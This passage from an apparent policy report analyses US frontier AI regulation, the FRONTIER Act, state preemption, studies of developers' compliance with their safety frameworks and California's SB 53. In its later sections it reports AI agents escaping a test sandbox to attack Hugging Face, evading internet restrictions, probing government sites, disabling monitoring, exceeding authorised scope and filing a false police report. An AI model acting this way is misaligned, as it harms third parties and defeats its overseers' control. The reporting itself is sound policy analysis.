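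The bill also limits risk. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of each. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $20 billion. A verifier who compared only expected values would approve it if the expected benefits were $50 billion, but another might give more weight to the worst case and reject it. The bill doesn't settle which would be right, and much would depend on the methods the Under Secretary approved.

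If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Federal officials could not restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, including through export rules, though they might still cite other security grounds.

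Under the FRONTIER Act, most violations of the reporting duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million for each day, so a month's delay could cost $30 million. The Act's rule against false statements is weaker than the states' rules, since it covers only statements in a transparency report that the developer knew were inaccurate or would give a false impression. Its definition of a critical safety incident is broader and would include the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt. In California and Illinois, these events count only if somebody dies or is hurt, or if the event meets another part of the definition.

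### What would happen to state laws

Sponsors of federal bills have offered companies one national rule in place of several state laws. In June 2026, before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but only for three years. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led the House's AI task force with Obernolte, still thought this went too far. He and his co-chairs on a Democratic AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

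The July bill's preemption is narrower but permanent. States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws. "New" could refer to laws passed after the federal one or to any duty aimed specifically at developers. Trahan's office resolves the ambiguity by naming the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets, though a court might give more weight to the bill's text.

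The clause would take effect on enactment, but the federal framework and audit would not become mandatory until a year later. Unless Congress aligned the dates, states would lose their power to enforce similar duties before the federal ones began. California's law, already in force, would be the most affected.

Illinois offers a way to avoid duplicate state and federal duties without cancelling state laws. A developer can comply with the Illinois law by following a federal law that state officials have designated as equivalent. The federal law must require incident reports and independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. The FRONTIER Act might well qualify, and a company that chose this route would then have one set of duties. The state could still sue if the company broke them, a risk some developers would like to avoid.

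Politico reported in November that Trahan was reworking her bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new version would displace only less stringent state laws. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop the next AI models with few people involved. California's 15-day deadline would presumably give way to a 72-hour federal one, but a state could still require raw test results if the federal law required only summaries.

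Lieu is drafting a bill, and Anthropic has drafted one too. Amodei wants a federal agency to have a blocking power that would be more routine than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer that didn't comply could not release its system and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Officials could run their own tests, so they would depend much less on the developer's account.

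Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That leaves them four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. President Trump could also veto a bill that left stricter state laws in place. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which means at least 31 more votes than the Democrats hold in the House and 11 more in the Senate if every member votes.

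States may act sooner. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November, and each can enact its own disclosure law until Congress passes a preemption clause.

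## Whether developers have kept to their own standards

For most of 2023 to 2025, the only American rules on testing frontier models, apart from Biden's reporting order, were those that developers had written or agreed to themselves. Researchers have since scored how well the companies kept these promises and how firmly they worded them. The researchers couldn't see the companies' internal records, so every score partly reflects what a company chose to publish.

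### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models. They scored all 16 signatories, giving a point only when a company's own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. The Forum's members may have scored well even without belonging to it, since they are among the largest developers and were all in the first group to sign.

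Protecting model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it and none got full marks. (The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9%, which can't be right, because the average would be only 21% even if the other five companies had each earned two of the three points.) Companies also scored low on rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and only those two had tested their models for every type of risk the commitment listed.

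These scores may miss a good deal of private compliance. Only one of the eight promises was to report publicly, so a company could guard its weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. Some evidence suggests this happened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that eight of 13 developers disclosed how they protected their weights, partly because the researchers had asked. The two studies cover different companies, and some may have improved their security since the first, but at least part of the low score in 2024 was probably due to companies not disclosing what they did.

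The scoring was generous in other ways. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies earned those points automatically because they made no models that generate either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time. Since companies earned about half of all the points, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

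The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company that had spent years testing its own models with deliberate attacks scored the same as one that started because it had promised the White House it would.

### What companies publish about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the only one of these measures with scores for several years. It scores each company out of 100 on how much it discloses about its main model, from the training data to how people use the model.

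| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that companies wrote for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven company reports; the researchers compiled the other six |

The average score rose in 2024 and fell almost to its starting level in the latest edition, published in December 2025. These changes are not a reliable measure of how open companies became, because the method also changed each time. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. In 2025 the researchers replaced 55 of the questions, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others harder. They also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The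 nine companies that had also taken part in 2024 averaged about 49, so the newcomers explain a good part of the fall.

Some of the decline was real, though. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In 2024, AI21 Labs published figures for the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, but it gave none of these for its 2025 model. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon lost six points or fewer. These companies all faced the same questions, so harder questions can't easily explain such large differences between them.

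Only a minority of the index concerns safety tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the time of release. Five named the outsiders they had hired to assess risks, and three published evidence that their safeguards worked. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them.

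IBM scored 95 on the index, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, and a frontier developer has more secrets that competitors would want. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the index covered all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, market pressure only discourages developers from disclosing conspicuously little, and it is much weaker than the theory of voluntary disclosure predicts.

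### How much the safety frameworks promise

A developer can easily keep to a safety framework that requires little of it, so Stelling and colleagues assessed what the twelve published frameworks require, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so a large part of the shortfall must have causes other than immature science. The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the best available practice would earn 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, which is routine in other industries. Immature science may better explain the low scores for stating how much risk is too much. Every company scored below 25% on that, usually because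 it relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

The low scores show how far the frameworks fall short of practice in much older industries, but not that anyone broke a promise. Several members of the team had helped write the risk-management scheme behind the criteria, and a different scheme would have given different percentages. The team gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality. A company may also do more or less than its framework says.

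At least one developer also missed the Seoul deadline of February 2025 for its framework. xAI published a draft that month and the final version on 20 August.

### How the frameworks have changed

Developers can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. Less than three months after Stelling and colleagues' study appeared, Anthropic replaced the text they had scored. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, asked how much of this rewriting companies disclose in their own accounts of it, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

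Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the successive versions of all twelve frameworks and compared twelve consecutive pairs, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding the wording was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a bad result. For example, changing "will" to "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without making it weaker or stronger isn't. Zhu sorted the material changes into three groups.

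| Revision | Before | After | The company's account | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | No release of a model at the "high" risk threshold | Release allowed if safeguards reduce the risk enough | States the change | Announced |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A warning level set at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" | "Substantially accelerating", with no figure | Says such definitions were "sharpened" | Partially announced |
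| OpenAI, April 2025 | A promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside evaluation at the company's discretion | Doesn't mention it | Silent |

Eight of the twelve revisions, containing 392 material changes in total, came with some kind of account. The accounts didn't mention 118 of these changes and mentioned another 134 only vaguely. If vaguely mentioned changes are counted as unannounced, 64% of the changes (252) were unannounced. If only the omitted changes are counted, the figure is 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

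Zhu also found that companies mostly loosened the commitments they revised. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to 48% if the 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision alone, are also counted as changes. Both percentages weight every change equally, so abandoning a promise to pause counts the same as holding a meeting less often.

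On the strict reading, companies were more likely to be silent about weakening a commitment (70%) than about strengthening one (52%). On the lenient reading the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies therefore seem to have described weakened commitments more vaguely than strengthened ones, but to have been about as likely to mention them in some form. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. The people who write these accounts may simply be more interested in what they have added.

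The study has serious weaknesses. Zhu is its only author, and no other person coded any of the changes. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. The lenient figure depends heavily on where the coder draws the line between a vague mention and none. It was 53% in an earlier round of coding, before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many of them. The strict figure moved only from 67% to 64%, but it would have been 49% if Zhu had counted by section instead of by single commitment.

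Eight revisions are also too few to compare types of account or periods. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to their framework. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it, which provides very little evidence about the law's effect. A company can satisfy such a duty by explaining why it changed its framework, without providing the list of changes that Zhu would require.

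For most of its revisions, Anthropic publishes a copy with every change marked. Zhu traced the changes in one of these copies and found all five material ones marked. On the strict reading, the prose summaries published with that copy did not identify two of the five.

Readers can also compare two versions of a framework if they have both. On nine occasions, companies replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Most of the replacements corrected spelling or links, but in one, in early 2025, Meta deleted a few words from its framework. The framework had covered models that matched or exceeded the abilities of existing frontier models, and after the change it covered only those that exceeded them.

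### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known retreat is Anthropic's. In its first framework, of September 2023, the company committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities got ahead of its safety procedures. In October 2024 it partly replaced this commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it couldn't immediately put the required safeguards in place. Zhu found no mention of that change in the company's account.

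A firm pledge by Anthropic about training remained in force until 2026. The company would compare each new model during training with the models that required stronger security. If the new model was as capable, Anthropic would stop training it until that security was in place.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed that pledge and another to delete a model's weights. Under the new text, if the company is in the lead, it will delay development or release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and Anthropic itself decides whether it has one.

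Anthropic announced this change and said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were difficult but still achievable in the current environment. It said it would continue to describe the risks that it thinks the whole industry must address together. It also said its models had not yet reached the higher levels of risk that the old pledge was meant for.

The argument behind this is reasonable. If one careful company stops and its competitors don't, the dangerous models still get built, and the careful company has less influence over how people use them. But the argument is awkward for supporters of self-regulation, because it implies that a promise to pause works only if competitors make it too, and a company can't bind its competitors. The new text is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul promise to hold back any model whose risks it couldn't keep within its own limits.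 That promise made no exception for a company that had fallen behind.

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what the pledge was for. The company never refused a pause that the old rule required, and it told people before it changed the rule. But customers and governments valued the pledge because the company was supposed to keep it even when doing so became expensive, and they now know that the company can withdraw it before that happens.

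### System cards that came late or not at all

Companies have also released models without first publishing safety test results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and never published a system card for it, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

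OpenAI's explanation is hard to reconcile with the White House commitments that the company signed in July 2023. Those commitments covered models more powerful than any on the market at the time, which included GPT-4, and GPT-4.1 was an improvement on GPT-4. The explanation works only if "frontier" means the best models at the time of each release. Google's explanation is weak too, because people could use the experimental version and were exposed to any dangers it had. Three weeks is a long time to wait for a card when anyone can try to misuse the model on the first day. Outsiders also can't use a late card to influence the decision to release, because by the time they can object to a test, the company has customers who depend on the product.

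None of these companies faced a penalty. California now requires the report by the time of release. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex has raised the question of what happens when a company is accused of breaking its own framework.

### Pauses and a withheld model

In 2026, developers also took steps that cost them money and that no law required. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI imposed a two-week suspension in August on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier, it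 had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI stopped work again in September. It said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. News agencies gave different reasons for the pause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's own report, attributed it to an agent that got past internet restrictions during training on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites.

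On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is the best evidence so far that self-regulation can work. The training pauses are weaker evidence because they followed incidents, and most companies would stop for a while after an accident that made the news. With Astra, the company seems to have given up a product launch that was only weeks away because of a test result, which is how safety frameworks are meant to work. A regulator with the same test result might have taken longer to reach the same decision, or had no power to make it.

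It is still only one case, and the public learned of it from a newspaper. Without the test results or the limit that the model failed to meet, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would treat its next model the same way. They also cannot tell how often developers have released a model despite a similar result, because they usually hear only about the models that were withheld. A company that withholds one of every two models with bad results is careful about half the time, but if it withholds only one in ten, the decision is little evidence of its standards.

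### Whether competition explains the changes

Anthropic strongly implied that it dropped its pledge because of competition. The other two leading developers had already made similar allowances. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Within ten months, each of the three had made at least one safeguard depend on what its rivals do.

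Such clauses can weaken standards even if nobody intends it. Suppose each of three developers has a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model with poor safeguards for its own reasons. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the other two may then relax their safeguards, each company's chance of either releasing such a model for its own reasons or being allowed to relax its safeguards rises from 10% to about 27%, though none has become more careless. The example overstates the effect a little, because the clauses allow a company to follow a competitor but do not require it to.

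Besides responding to competition, developers may have dropped some early thresholds because they were hard to apply. For example, there is no agreed way to measure whether AI progress has doubled in speed, and a company that discovers this after publishing its framework has a good reason to revise it. Google DeepMind could still have told readers that it had removed the figure.

Regulation can also lower a standard. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule with its regulatory obligations. The European Code of Practice calls for an assessment at least once a year, so Microsoft had been doing more than the rules required and cut back to the minimum.

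The pauses of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the idea that developers always put competition first. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work while their competitors were free to continue. But they did so after embarrassing breaches, and a few months after the American government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market. They may have feared another shutdown more than losing a few weeks to a competitor. If so, the government's action contributed to the pauses, even though no law required them.

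The companies tend to keep promises that put them at little disadvantage to their rivals, and to make the more disadvantageous ones conditional or leave them to collective agreement. Dario Amodei followed this pattern in his September essay, saying that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators at once but would have to wait for the rest of the industry and for governments before slowing development.

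## What compelled disclosure has produced so far

Only two laws in force in 2026, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, imposed duties concerning frontier safety results. Officials have not yet been able to enforce either for a full year. Such laws succeed if officials learn something they would not otherwise have known, and if any standard changes as a result.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already publishing frameworks and system cards before SB 53 took effect, so the law's main addition is to require summaries of risks from internal use and reports of critical safety incidents, which go only to the state. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't count them. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary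 of them every year. For now, the public has to judge the law mainly by a dispute over one model and a break-in that the law didn't cover.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework, which SB 53 had made binding a few weeks earlier.

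The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI answered that the model didn't need them. It had written in the system card that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and it believed the model lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said the card was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

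Anyone can make the case against OpenAI from public documents if a high cyber rating is enough to require the safeguards, but if the model must also be autonomous, the case depends on test results that only OpenAI has in full. OpenAI has no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on "proxy evaluations" and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project argues that these can't show that the model lacks this autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An investigator would need to know which proxies the staff chose, what score would have counted as autonomy, and whether they set that score before testing. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish any of this.

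The clarification also exposes a loophole in the duty to justify material changes to a framework. A developer can use a system card to explain what the existing text has always meant, then say that it has changed nothing. It could narrow a commitment this way on the day of a release, when keeping the commitment would start to cost money.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and has taken no publicly known action over the model. The law made the complaint more serious, because a year earlier it would have concerned only a broken promise. But the dispute has not led to the release of any test results beyond those OpenAI chose to publish. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about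 it. Even that is hard to enforce when the plan is ambiguous.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on the models got out and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
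|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI doesn't notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, publish reports on the attack |
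| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The dates of the attack and of the company's discovery come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. According to that report, OpenAI went public a day after it identified its agents, well within California's 15-day limit for reporting incidents. A shorter deadline would not have led to earlier disclosure, because the delay came from OpenAI's failure to notice sooner. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had "ignored or missed signs" of escaped agents for weeks beforehand.

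SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. According to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident suggests why. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is hurt, and other harm counts only if it amounts to a catastrophe under the law. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

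Arguably, the third provision applied, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and not deception. But the developer makes that judgement first and has little reason to read the definition broadly. The duty to publish a transparency report didn't help either, because it arises when a developer releases a model. More detailed reports or higher fines would have made no difference in July, because the problem was what the law covered. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act, with its broader definition, would probably have required a report.

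OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and didn't support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that after the breach, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

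That definition fits the Hugging Face attack but would miss other failures. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four campaign groups filed in November against five developers, lists a false report that an AI model submitted to the Philadelphia police, which a model could do without breaking into anything.

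A Business Insider journalist suggested that OpenAI's stance let it advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing down. That may be part of the motive, but OpenAI was best placed to know what happened, and it had accepted that a model can do serious damage before its release. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks 18 days earlier.

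An intrusion in Australia raises the separate question of whom a developer must tell. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The campaign groups' complaint describes one target as a government healthcare database and cites news reports of 23 September. If these are the same events, at least 12 weeks passed between the access and those reports. The dates don't show when OpenAI discovered the access or how long it then took to tell the Australian government. A reporting deadline could shorten only the time between discovering the access and reporting it.

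SB 53 would not have given the Australians a right to be told anyway. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that reports go to state officials, who may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. That list does not include foreign governments or private companies that a model has attacked.

### What officials learned by investigating

Because no report was due under SB 53, officials turned to older powers. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to Altman on 3 August came from states without frontier AI laws. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), drew its facts from news reports and Hugging Face's account of the attack. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of records, including those on earlier intrusions, the safety of its test environments and warnings from staff.

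The letter asked OpenAI only to keep the records, not to hand them over, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presents it as a demand for transparency.

The attorneys general also asked the company to stop any internal test that prompts its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it can run such tests responsibly. The request was understandable after a test had just gone so wrong, but it also shows that concern about dangerous tests can conflict with the wish for evidence.

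California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), or in October, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is the company's own, and most of those episodes may have been minor, but officials can learn much more from it about how well a developer contains its models than from a summary in a system card. The figure seems to have come from the investigation, not from a report under SB 53.

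Bonta says he still doesn't know the full scope of the problem, because OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions". OpenAI calls its response "extensive and transparent", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

The lawsuit is based on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state can use the unfair competition law to sue over breaches of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53. But Bonta is asking for the unfair competition law's penalty, which is $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, compared with a maximum of $80 million for 80 violations of SB 53. Courts can count violations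 in other ways, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, which could cost it far more.

Some of the state's evidence comes from what OpenAI chose to publish. The complaint cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). As in New Mexico's cases against Meta, prosecutors would have had less to quote if the company had disclosed less.

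A year earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law provided no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That looks right so far, since a watchdog group raised the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and the victim was the first to disclose the July attack.

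### False assumptions about transparency laws

Similar problems arise with laws that require developers to disclose their training data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, identify three fallacies in such laws. Each consists of overlooking a gap:

- the specification gap, between a law's purpose and the information it requires;
- the enforcement gap, between what companies must disclose on paper and what anyone makes sure they disclose accurately;
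- the impact gap, between disclosure and any real change in what developers do or the public understands.

Shen and colleagues cite the example of California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training data. They distinguish such documentation from access to the data itself, which can mean finding out whether a particular item is in the dataset, seeing a sample, or getting the whole dataset. Someone who wants to know whether a company trained a model on their medical records needs at least the first kind of access, because a general description won't help.

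The specification gap applies almost unchanged to safety results. SB 53 also requires documentation, but deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards takes evidence closer to the logs. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) goes further, arguing that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That is a little unfair, because transparency reports must summarise the results of risk assessments as well as the company's plans. The EU's Code of Practice requires sample runs, which come closer to what Shen and colleagues would call subset access.

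The enforcement gap should be easier to close for safety tests than for training data. Testers can repeat a hacking test and see whether they get roughly the score the developer reported. But they can't reliably work out from a finished model what the developer trained it on, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it. Omissions are hard to detect in both cases. Incidents are even harder to check, because nobody can rerun a break-in. The evidence is in the logs of the developer and the victim, and the victim may not know it has been attacked.

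The impact gap should also be smaller for safety results, at least where it depends on readers. Shen and colleagues cite research that most people find the large amount of information from mandatory disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful. Unlike a nutrition label, which fails if shoppers ignore it, a safety report can be useful if a few experts read it closely. The Midas Project took only days to spot the apparent breach in February, but it then depended on the attorney general to act.

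### Whether officials can use the reports

The Office of Emergency Services also needs people who can interpret what developers send. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that otherwise likes the law's narrow scope, points out in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that developers must file quarterly summaries of internal risk even when nothing has changed. It warns that the summaries could become a formality unless the office analyses them and shares what it learns.

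Ten developers reporting every quarter would send 40 summaries a year, which is manageable. A wider duty to report incidents could bring in many more documents. If five developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, the office would receive 400 reports, or more than one a day. Most would probably describe small failures, and staff would have to spot a serious incident like the Hugging Face one quickly enough to warn people.

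In the Carnegie report of November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues list this sorting of incident reports among the choices California faces in carrying out SB 53. The state must also decide which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. These are basic questions to still be deciding more than a year after Newsom signed the law, and Singer and her colleagues expect the early decisions to shape how California manages AI risk for years. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which should give the office some of the expertise it needs.

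The law's first annual review is due by 1 January 2027. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, and the legislature then decides. The review doesn't have to consider the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face attack. The first public summary of incidents could therefore contain little or nothing about 2026, even though one company told the attorney general of more than 80 losses of control that year.

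In Europe, the AI Office should have better evidence, because signatories of the Code of Practice must send it detailed results in their Model Reports. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers that don't answer its formal requests for information. But Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell what officials have learned from them or whether officials have asked a developer to change anything. Penalties may also take a long time, as the Commission's case against X took two years.

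### Proposals for new standards

There is no public sign that any government has changed a standard because of test results it received under a disclosure law. California may soon change its standards, but because of incidents that its law missed.

On 18 September 2026 Newsom issued an executive order that convened experts to recommend stronger AI safety laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. He released their proposals two months later. Under these proposals, the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing during training as well as at deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.

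The law's main failure in July was that it covered too little, which wider incident reporting and tests during training would address. The experts would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A shorter deadline would help when a company delays reporting an incident it knows about, but not when it hasn't noticed that its agents are missing.

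The state would license auditors to make up for limited expertise in government, and the experts suggest that officials consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

This partly bears out the theory behind compelled disclosure. Evidence of a serious failure became public in July, and by November officials had proposed standards in response. But the evidence came from a victim, the developer's own announcement and an investigation, so it is weak evidence about whether routine reports would have the same effect. The proposals also mainly cover how companies test, monitor and contain their models, and as announced they don't specify what test result would make a model too dangerous to release.

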